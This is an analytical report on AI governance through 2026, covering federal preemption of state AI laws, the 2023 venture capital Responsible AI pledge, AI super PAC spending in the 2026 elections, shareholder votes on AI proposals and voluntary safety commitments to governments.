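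### Floor or ceiling

Amodei argued in November 2026 that Congress should set minimum rules for every developer and that states should be able to add to them. Anthropic had also wanted stronger federal powers than OpenAI did. In June, Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Amodei has changed his position too. In his 2025 essay against the moratorium, he wrote that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws with a single national framework. That would have limited what states could require to a fairly low level, since companies would have had to disclose their safety practices but not meet any standard for them. Under his current, more demanding position, Anthropic would be subject to any stricter law a state might pass.

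The history of these bills favours a federal floor that states can exceed. If Congress had turned SB 53 into a national ceiling at the start of 2026, Illinois could not have required audits, and OpenAI would have had no state audit law to include in its blueprint. Congress might also take years to correct a weak ceiling, and states could not strengthen it in the meantime. A ceiling makes more sense for tests that depend on classified information, where 50 separate systems would waste the time of scarce experts. Congress could reserve those tests for a federal agency and still let states require audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

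Google's position has moved in the same general direction as OpenAI's. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, and its lobbyists supported the moratorium. By August 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Google now evidently accepts that Congress should legislate on frontier AI, although the blueprint does not commit it to supporting any particular bill.

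Meta and Microsoft have been less explicit about preemption. Their lobbying for the 2025 moratorium is still the clearest evidence of their views. It shows that they wanted relief from state laws, but not what federal rules they would accept, because the moratorium contained none.

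## Venture capital firms: the 2023 Responsible AI pledge and later political spending

In 2023, dozens of venture capital firms promised to help start-ups build AI responsibly. Marc Andreessen rejected the promise from the start. He and fellow venture capitalist Ben Horowitz later gave $50 million to a group trying to influence the 2026 congressional elections, because whether federal law overrides state AI laws depends on who sits in Congress. Most of the firms known to have made the promise are not among the group's disclosed donors, so the spending does not show that they abandoned their principles.

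### How a venture investor can affect safety

A venture firm can ask for a company's safety tests during due diligence, the checks it makes before investing, and decline to invest if there are none. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2024) expected investors who had signed the 2023 pledge to look for forecasts of a product's risks, detailed testing procedures and evidence that someone at the company oversaw its use of AI.

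An investor can also put safety requirements in the contract. For example, a start-up might agree to hire outside testers before each release and tell its investors about serious incidents. A contract gives the investor a legal claim, which a public pledge usually doesn't. But suing a company reduces the value of the investor's own shares in it. An investor that pays in instalments has an easier remedy, because it can withhold the next payment.

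Some investors get a seat on the board, where they can question managers and vote to replace the chief executive. Venture capitalists don't typically control the companies they back, although several together may hold a majority, as Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* pointed out. Investors can also apply pressure from outside the boardroom. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, several of the company's investors were central to the push to bring him back, according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*.

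Venture firms' bluntest tool for promoting safety is choosing which companies to fund, but it works badly on the most sought-after ones. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Funds were promising their own backers "access" to such companies. An investor competing for access can't easily demand safety terms, because the company can take someone else's money. Venture firms therefore have more bargaining power over young companies with few other offers than over the companies whose models are most likely to cause a catastrophe.

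### The Responsible Innovation Labs pledge

The 2023 pledge concerned young companies and originated at General Catalyst, a large American venture firm. Its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, promoted "responsible innovation", the idea that technology can both benefit society and earn strong returns. The Information reported that this philosophy had attracted "a loud chorus of jeers" from other venture capitalists. Taneja and two former executives of the payments company Stripe founded Responsible Innovation Labs, the nonprofit that organised the pledge, according to Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*.

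The nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs began with fairly ambitious plans. Its *Overview* of the project described a future protocol as both a practical guide and an "accountability mechanism" for start-ups and investors. The working group included staff from General Catalyst, Meta, Anthropic and Salesforce. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the project and contributed to the draft.

The US Commerce Department gave feedback on the commitments, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped launch them in San Francisco on 14 November 2023. Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, said the government could not rely on promises from only the biggest AI companies, according to Government Technology. The department did not take on enforcement of the pledge.

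Signatories endorsed five broad commitments:

- adopt Responsible AI throughout the organisation, including through internal governance;
- be appropriately transparent and keep documentation;
- forecast the risks and benefits of AI;
- audit and test products for safety;
- gather feedback and keep making improvements.

The 35 initial signatories included General Catalyst, Felicis, Bain Capital, IVP, Insight Partners and Lux Capital, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). The nonprofit also published a longer protocol with advice on setting up a Responsible AI team, running safety tests and consulting outsiders.

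The commitments gave investors wide discretion. In the version that Axios described before the launch, venture firms would "consider" certain commitments during due diligence and encourage the companies they backed to do the same. A firm could invest in a start-up that it knew had done no safety testing and still say that it had considered the matter. The pledge included no reporting requirement or penalty. Gaurab Bansal, who ran the nonprofit, hoped that founders would check whether investors kept their promises and that investors would check on founders. But a founder who needs more money is unlikely to embarrass an investor, and an investor has little reason to publicise failings at a company it has backed.

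Bansal also made a business case for the pledge, telling Axios that trust would help AI companies grow and that building in responsible practices early was more efficient. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital argued that people would adopt AI more widely if they felt comfortable with it. Those incentives are real, especially for start-ups selling to hospitals or banks, which may ask to see test results, but they are much weaker when the people at risk are not the customers.

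The organisers and the government also had different hopes for what would follow. A Commerce official called voluntary commitments a possible "bridge to regulation", while Axios reported that the project was partly meant to head off government regulation. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Taneja said "it's less about regulation" and more about "governance, self-regulation, and re-establishing trust".

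### "Absolutely not"

Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, reposted an announcement of the pledge with the words "Absolutely not". Some founders also objected. According to PYMNTS, some people in the AI field pulled out of meetings with venture capitalists, saying that statements like the pledge endangered open-source research and contributed to regulatory capture. One chief executive thanked the signatories for a "very helpful list to not accept money from".

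Jeremy Howard of the AI research group Fast.AI objected to the commitment on testing, arguing that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do so is likely to make it less safe. Howard was right that testers can't anticipate everything people will do with such a model, and the nonprofit invited the criticism by writing "audit and test to ensure product safety". But tests can find dangerous faults even if they can't prove that a model has none. Other critics said venture firms were ill-equipped to audit AI models, which was a fair practical point, though firms could hire better-qualified people.

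Taneja answered the critics the next day. He stressed the value of open-source AI, promised founders at every stage a better chance to be heard in Washington, and distinguished internal governance from regulation. He also warned against bad regulation, citing some of the EU's proposals. He withdrew none of the commitments, but the episode showed other firms that signing could lose them deals, since the most promising founders can choose among investors.

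### What happened to the pledge

The pledge kept growing after the backlash. By 15 February 2024, over 100 venture funds "and others in the technology industry" had signed, according to Lowenstein Sandler. That figure is hard to compare with the original 35 because it mixes investors with other signatories. Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, which reproduces text from the nonprofit's tax filing, gives a similar figure, nearly 100 "member firms and advisors", but some of them had joined to support the group's charter or other commitments.

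No named signatory is publicly known to have withdrawn from the pledge. That is weak evidence that the signatories kept their promises, because a firm could stop making the checks without telling anyone. There seems to be no public count of signatories after February 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list has changed since then.

Responsible Innovation Labs kept working but turned to other subjects. Its newsletter's list of resources includes an elections playbook from April 2024, advice for start-ups after that November's election and an essay from June 2025 called "Growth, for Good", but no update to the AI protocol. In 2025 another nonprofit, the Startups and Society Initiative, merged into the group and directed its supporters to a September summit for start-up builders. By June 2026 the group described its work as "coaching, content, and community" in the invitation to *How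 We Build*, its event about data centres and energy. The invitation did not mention the pledge.

The pledge therefore appears to have lapsed as a collective effort, though the organisation behind it still exists. It is unknown whether individual signatories still apply the pledge. They could have made this much easier to judge by publishing how many AI start-ups they examined each year and how often a safety concern changed a deal's terms or ended it.

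Other investors have taken up similar ideas. Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes work with two investor networks on tools and evidence for judging AI companies. Under Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, investors should consider a company's effects on free societies throughout the investment as well as at the start. This addresses the risk that a start-up changes its product long after due diligence ends, though Paladin's principles are also voluntary.

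### General Catalyst in 2023 and 2025

General Catalyst's later statements are the easiest of any signatory's to compare with the pledge. In October 2023, Taneja said the industry needed "a framework of accountability, explainability, transparency". His colleague Marc Bhargava appeared before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 21 May 2025, a day before the House voted to suspend state AI laws.

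*Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava* (Bhargava, 2025) was still largely consistent with the firm's pledge. Bhargava said the firm routinely assessed "ethical and operational risks" in AI companies before investing. He wanted investors to demand transparency and efforts to reduce bias while companies were still developing their products. He also recommended audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits. The testimony is the best public evidence that a signatory continued to apply the pledge, although Bhargava did not mention the pledge by name or give an example of a deal the firm had turned down.

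Bhargava preferred a national framework to "a patchwork of state policies", but he did not ask Congress to suspend state laws without replacing them. He warned that a lack of guardrails could harm society and erode public trust.

Three months later, General Catalyst's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) took quite a different tone. It described the Trump administration's plan as a shift "from cautious regulation to strategic acceleration" and said the plan validated the firm's investment thesis. It told founders that the end of President Biden's executive order on AI had greatly changed the situation for companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. The firm also advised start-ups to build in security from the beginning and focus on low-risk uses in healthcare, but it did not mention audits, bias or forecasts of harm. Its advice on transparency was to develop "clear narratives,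 with technical substance", which treats transparency largely as a selling point.

The article was business advice for founders, so its omissions are less revealing than they would be in testimony to Congress. General Catalyst changed its emphasis to suit a new administration but did not reverse its position. In 2023, Taneja had presented the pledge as an alternative to heavy regulation, so the firm could welcome a president who regulated less without contradicting what Taneja had said.

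### The SV Angel letter

On 4 March 2024, the investor Ron Conway and his venture firm, SV Angel, published *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter that required even less of its signatories. The signatories said they were "committed to building AI that will contribute to a better future for humanity" and accepted a shared responsibility to "maximize AI’s benefits and mitigate the risks". As Fortune (2024) noted, the letter listed no specific actions.

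More than 300 organisations and people soon signed the letter, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to VentureBeat. The total later reached 701. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, said in TechTarget's *Open letter promising better AI for the future lacks action* that the letter made him furious "because it's a nothing letter". Michael Bennett, an AI policy adviser at Northeastern University, said it felt a little like public relations for OpenAI, which Elon Musk had sued days earlier, though OpenAI did not seem to have started the letter.

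Shah's criticism was harsh but correct. An investor that signed the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge and never asked about safety testing would have neglected something it had promised to encourage. It is hard to think of anything AI companies normally do that would clearly conflict with the SV Angel letter. Its signatories said AI should improve people's lives, and nearly every AI company believes its products do.

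### Andreessen Horowitz's opposition

Andreessen rejected the pledge in November 2023, so Andreessen Horowitz's later political spending did not break a promise of this kind. In December 2023, the firm said it would start donating to members of Congress who shared its views on technology. Horowitz called the firm "non-partisan, one-issue voters" and said it would oppose candidates who wanted to "choke off important technologies". In 2024, the firm opposed California's SB 1047.

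Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said in December 2024 that he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). Eight months later, the firm helped launch the largest AI campaign group in the country. This shows how little outsiders can learn about a firm's plans from a partner's stated intentions, although Casado had not promised that the firm would stay out of politics.

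The firm's position has stayed much the same while its spending has grown. Common Dreams reported that the firm and its founders had put $115 million into influencing the 2026 elections, including money for cryptocurrency campaigns as well as AI.

John O'Farrell, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner hired in 2010 as its first outside general partner, criticised the firm in The New York Times on 11 June 2026. He objected that the firm and other venture investors were giving large sums to groups that set out to undermine candidates who favoured stricter AI rules, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation* (Miller, 2026). In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026), he recalled Apple's 1984 advertisement as a manifesto for technology's power to break up concentrations of power.

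The group's campaign in New York that month showed that O'Farrell had described the strategy accurately. But in *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*, Wilkins called O'Farrell a former general partner, so his criticism does not show that the current partners disagree among themselves.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 and planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). It wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. It has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that runs issue campaigns.

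Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the group's money, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* list these donors:

| Donor | Amount | Connection to the earlier pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | Rejected the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | None known |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | $25 million | OpenAI signed the SV Angel letter |
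| Ron Conway | $500,000 | Launched the SV Angel letter |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | None known |

Conway is the clearest link between a pledge and the campaign. In SV Angel's 2024 letter, he and the other signatories asked people to spread AI's benefits and reduce its risks. In October 2025, 19 months after the letter was published, he gave $500,000 to a group that opposes politicians who want stricter rules about those risks. He did not break a promise, because the signatories had not said whether they would support or oppose regulation, but the donation is better evidence of his position on regulation than the letter is.

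None of the firms named as early signatories of the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge appears among the largest disclosed donors. They could still have given to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counted $80.8 million raised by the super PACs over the whole election cycle. The public therefore cannot trace about $60 million of the announced total to particular donors, though some of it may have been pledges rather than cash.

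Even if a signatory gave money, it would not necessarily have broken its pledge, because the commitments concerned how companies build AI and how investors choose companies. A firm could insist on thorough testing at its start-ups and also believe that states should not require it, which is close to Taneja's position.

The Brockmans' donation is also in tension with OpenAI's public positions. The company expressed support for New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul signed a weaker version of it. Six months later, a group partly funded by OpenAI's president was spending millions to defeat the act's co-author, Alex Bores. The Brockmans gave their own money, so this was not formally OpenAI's campaign, but lawmakers could reasonably wonder which position to expect when they next wrote a bill.

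### Anthropic and the other side

Anthropic supported the opposing network, Public First, which favours stronger safeguards. It gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, according to WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow its gift to be spent on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

The condition on Anthropic's gift has a limited effect because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's policy research and advertising, other donors have less need to fund that work and can give to election campaigns instead. The two networks are also similarly opaque. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, although Anthropic chose to disclose its own gift, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

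According to the same article, the policy differences are less stark than the labels "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" suggest. Both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online. They disagree mainly over how far a federal standard should override state laws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result too, but it was supporting rules that would also bind itself, unlike an investor who wants fewer rules for its portfolio companies.

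By late June, the safety campaign's super PACs had outspent groups such as Leading the Future, nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Meta had set up its own super PAC in California to support candidates from either party who opposed AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported that Meta was expected to spend tens of millions of dollars through the PAC.

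### The 2026 elections

In March, candidates backed by Leading the Future won all three of the Republican House primaries described in Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), each in a district that Republicans could expect to hold in November. The group spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for one of the winners, Chris Gober of Texas. The advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). His win is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, though the group could still benefit if Gober remembered its support.

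The networks' most expensive clash was over Bores, who sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Before the June primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown lawmakers that writing an AI safety law could bring millions of dollars in attacks, but the candidate who beat Bores was not an opponent of regulation.

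Both networks became more cautious as public anger over data centres and lost jobs grew. Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

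Spending on safe seats can make a campaign group look more successful than it is. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but its candidates won only 10 (about 56%) of the 18 contests that White considered competitive. White found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

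Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had lost its own most expensive race, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest contests also lost, which weakens that claim somewhat. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, so many voters may have been concerned about electricity bills and local land rather than frontier safety.

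Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he did not promise that OpenAI's executives would stop spending it. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, enough for another effort the size of its attack on Bores while Congress debates preemption.

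## Pension funds, asset managers and shareholder votes on AI

Venture firms raise much of their money from pension funds and other institutional investors. Since 2022, a growing coalition of institutional investors has pressed technology companies on ethical AI, while the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge appears to have lapsed. But BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest asset managers, are not in the coalition, and they now vote against nearly every social and environmental proposal from other shareholders.

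### What institutional investors can do

An institutional investor usually starts with private engagement, in which its staff write to a company, meet its managers and ask for changes. Companies may reveal more in private than they would publish, but outsiders can't see what the investor asked for, and the company doesn't have to reply.

An investor can also file a shareholder proposal, a request that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. These proposals are usually advisory in the United States, so a board may ignore even one that passes. Companies that wanted to keep a proposal off the ballot used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, whether they agreed that it could be excluded, but the staff stopped giving substantive answers before the 2026 meeting season. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an analysis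 by a firm that advises investors on voting, shows the effect at Amazon. Four of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached the ballot, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

Voting against directors is a stronger threat because it puts their jobs at risk. Majority Action, which campaigns for investors to do more about AI, found in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. Two smaller funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, did, but they will consider opposing directors over AI only if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, will also consider it if a poorly governed company's AI has an "egregious social impact". Railpen's rule is better suited to frontier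 risks because a company can endanger the public long before its shareholders lose money.

Investors in a venture fund typically commit money for about ten years and do not choose the start-ups, so they need to set any safety conditions before they sign. For example, they could require the fund to check each start-up's safety tests and report serious incidents. After signing, their main leverage is the threat not to invest in the manager's next fund.

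### The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, launched the coalition in September 2022. Its first lead investors were Boston Common Asset Management and Fidelity International, which is separate from the American company Fidelity Investments. The coalition focuses mainly on bias, privacy and human rights, so its work is more about Responsible AI than about preventing catastrophe.

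The coalition began with the modest goal of persuading large technology companies to publish AI principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2022) reported that only 20 of the 150 companies in its ranking had done so. The Alliance wrote to the other 130, and investors followed up with 44 companies.

| Date | Investors | Assets they manage | Ranked companies with AI principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 31 | $6.3 trillion | 20 of 150 |
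| September 2023 | 34 | $6.9 trillion | 52 of 200 |
| February 2024 | Not stated | $8.5 trillion | 52 of 200, as of September 2023 |
| September 2024 | 61 | Not stated | 71 of 200 |
| November 2025 | 64 | $11.3 trillion | Not stated |

The asset figures cover everything the members manage, not just their stakes in technology companies, so they exaggerate the coalition's power over any one company. They are also imprecise. The $8.5 trillion figure comes from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), but the Alliance's press release five days later, *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024), gave $7.59 trillion.

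At least one investor has left. The member list in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) marks the Church of England Pensions Board as a former member but seems to count it in the total of 64, which would leave 63 current members. Ethical Partners Funds Management, an Australian firm, was on the 2023 list but is not on the 2025 one. The Alliance does not explain either change. The other 31 investors named in 2023 were still members in 2025.

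### What the coalition counts as success

The World Benchmarking Alliance says that 19 of the 44 companies published their first AI principles during the coalition's first phase, which ended in early 2024. That may be too many, because the Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) also gave a total of 19, which seems to combine 14 companies from the 2021 ranking with five that the Alliance had only just started to assess. All 44 came from the 2021 ranking, so on those figures no more than 14 of them had published principles by September 2023.

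It is also hard to know how many companies acted because of the investors. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, which gave technology companies a separate reason to publish something about AI ethics. The Alliance describes the link as a correlation, but says some companies privately confirmed that investor pressure had prompted or hastened their decision.

In 2024 the coalition went beyond asking for principles and began asking companies to disclose who oversees AI, how they put their principles into practice and how they assess the effects on human rights. The 2025 progress report still measures success mostly by whether companies reply and what they publish. Of the 76 companies investors tried to reach, 52 (68%) responded and 31 agreed to a meeting.

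The 52 companies that responded include Alphabet and Amazon because a bare acknowledgement counted as a response. The Alliance says Microsoft was the only large American cloud provider to go beyond "cursory acknowledgment". Meta did not respond. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were private companies at the time, were not on the list, so the coalition had no real dialogue with any of the five main frontier developers.

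The number of ranked companies with an AI ethics committee or similar body rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. But by early 2026 only 38% of major technology companies published AI principles, compared with 35.5% (71 of 200) in September 2024, and none disclosed the results of human rights impact assessments, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*.

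The 2025 report increases the pressure by naming the companies that did not reply, and it urges investors to file more shareholder proposals. Mercy Investment Services, a coalition member, helped file the 2026 proposals asking Amazon, Meta and Alphabet how they would reconcile AI's electricity use with their climate commitments, according to As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech’s AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026).

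### Votes on AI proposals, 2024 to 2026

Support for AI proposals has fallen sharply, but so has support for environmental and social proposals in general. "Anti-ESG" proposals, which oppose things like diversity programmes and climate targets, averaged only about 1.6% support in 2026. The first row below comes from Glass Lewis, and the others come from ISS data reported in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). Both firms advise investors on voting.

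| Average support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| AI proposals at major US companies | Not stated | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| All environmental and social proposals | 15.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| The same, without anti-ESG proposals | Not stated | 14.3% | 15.2% |

If support for AI proposals at the three companies had fallen only in line with the general decline in 2025, it would have been about 14.6%. It was 9.8%, so the general decline explains only a little over half of the drop. This estimate is rough because shareholders vote on only a handful of AI proposals at the three companies each year, and the topics change.

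Average support for AI proposals fell again in 2026, while support for other proposals, excluding anti-ESG ones, rose slightly. The fall probably had more to do with the mix of proposals than with investors changing their minds. Proposals that came back for a second year got about as much support as before. Support for a report on data centres and climate targets went from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon, and support for a report on the use of outside data to train AI went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Proposals with very little support lowered the average, such as one to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI (3.7%) and one to create a workers' AI council at Amazon (0.001%).

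Two earlier studies were more encouraging. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) found that support for most AI proposals had fallen less than support for environmental and social proposals generally. But its very wide definition of "AI-related" included climate and child safety proposals at companies with a large AI business. The research firm Morningstar found average support of 30% for 15 AI proposals, compared with 16% for about 400 others, according to IPE. Morningstar counted only votes by shareholders independent of the company, which raises the percentages. Its data also ended on 7 May 2025, before that year's meetings at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Morningstar, *Proxy Voting Insights*, 2025).

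Excluding insiders' votes greatly increases the measured support for proposals at Meta and Alphabet, where special shares give the founders 60.8% and 52.9% of the votes. If the founders opposed the proposal on training data and everyone voted, about 26% of the other votes at each company were in favour. The raw percentages therefore understate support among outside investors, but they still accurately reflect a proposal's chances, since none can pass at either company if the founders oppose it.

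### How the largest managers voted

*Divergent Mandates* (Khaliq and Smith, 2026) compiles voting records for the year to June 2025 on all social and environmental proposals except anti-ESG ones. The records do not separate out AI proposals, but they show how unlikely some managers were to support one.

| Manager | Social proposals supported | Environmental proposals supported |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0% | 0% |
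| BlackRock | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Fidelity | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| JPMorgan | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| State Street | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| Northern Trust | 33.1% | 32.8% |

Vanguard supported none of the 142 social and 71 environmental proposals it voted on, so it backed no AI proposal in those categories. Support rates depend somewhat on how analysts classify proposals. For example, Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report* puts State Street's and Fidelity's support for social proposals at about 15.6% each.

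The largest asset managers began cutting their support for sustainability proposals before support for AI proposals collapsed. The ten largest US firms made their biggest cuts in support for significant sustainability proposals in the 2024 proxy year, and the next ten made theirs in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Sustainability* (2026). The Forum's *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (2024) reported that BlackRock and Vanguard considered many of the proposals "prescriptive", "redundant" or "not material". AI proposals at the three technology companies still averaged 21.4% support in 2024, so AI seems to have been a partial exception at first.

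European managers' support for shareholder proposals also fell, though from a much higher level. It went from 60.3% in 2023 to 46.7% in 2025, according to Portfolio Institutional's *US asset manager support for management resolutions rises during 2025 proxy season*.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, has been more willing to challenge companies over AI. In 2026 it backed a proposal at Meta for an assessment of AI and data privacy, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*. It also backed a proposal asking Alphabet to disclose more about the risks of government use of its cloud and AI technology (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). That vote came less than two months after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

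### What investors say about AI in venture capital

VentureESG, a group that promotes responsible investing, interviewed 26 large institutions that invest in venture funds. Two of its staff described the results in *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, published by ImpactAlpha in early 2025. None of the institutions planned to do less responsible investing than two years earlier, and most planned to do more, though some might be less open about it. About three-quarters saw the harm that data and AI can do to society as a significant long-term investment risk.

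Only about five of the 26 institutions (19%) thought they had enough expertise to develop a responsible investing approach for AI. The institutions tended to rely on venture managers' knowledge while admitting that they could not properly evaluate those managers. This is a serious weakness because a condition on a venture fund does little if the investor can't tell whether the fund has met it.

The article does not explain how VentureESG chose the 26. Institutions that agree to discuss responsible investing with a group that promotes it are probably more committed than average. The finding that none planned to do less is therefore weak evidence about institutions in general. The admission about expertise is more convincing because it is unflattering.

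In March 2026 the same researchers, now at Reframe Venture, worked with the Project Liberty Institute and the investor network ImpactVC to publish a survey of 56 venture investors. According to the Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026), over 90% saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure that prioritises responsible design, such as tools for testing and governing AI. About 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially.

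According to Project Liberty, the organisers distributed the survey through Reframe Venture's and ImpactVC's own communities. Reframe Venture's community includes about 500 venture investors interested in responsible investment, and ImpactVC's has more than 700 members, so the 56 respondents were a small part of an already sympathetic group. An investor can also see a market for safety tools without demanding safety from the companies in its portfolio. It could fund a company that sells AI tests and never ask its other start-ups to use them.

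### Did institutional investors follow the venture firms?

Institutional investors split, and the coalition's members moved in the opposite direction from the Responsible Innovation Labs signatories as a group. They recruited more investors, asked more of companies and named the companies that ignored them. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Latest insights* page lists a new investor statement for 2026.

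The largest American asset managers moved closer to the venture firms that wanted less outside pressure on AI companies, but they voted against shareholder proposals rather than funding election campaigns. They had no public AI policy to reverse, but they were supporting fewer social and environmental proposals in general, and AI proposals lost many votes as a result.

Pension funds have a financial reason to care more about AI risks than venture firms do. A venture fund can do very well if one start-up succeeds, even if that company's products harm other businesses. A large pension fund owns shares across the economy, so it would bear some of the losses from that harm. Vanguard and BlackRock also hold shares in thousands of companies, so their clients should have the same reason to care, but this has had little visible effect on how the two firms vote.

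## Promises to governments: how well they are kept and who can enforce them

AI companies have been much more willing to make promises to governments than to their shareholders. Since 2023, most of the large developers have joined shared pledges at the White House (twice), at a summit in Seoul and at the invitation of King Charles III. None of these pledges carries a penalty. But a company may break the law if it misleads people about its safety work, and California has recently made such deception easier to punish.

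### The four pledges

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
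- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fall short;
- study risks to society, such as bias;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16. Commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on much the same subjects came into force.

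The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on catastrophic risk. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep this promise by raising them.

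Of the four pledges, only the Seoul commitments include a promise to stop. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed them, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or dropped their own promises to pause. No signatory is publicly known to have withdrawn from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's position is the hardest to reconcile with them, because it now cites its rivals' conduct as the reason it can't promise to pause, and the Seoul text makes no exception for careless rivals. The clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks raise the same problem.

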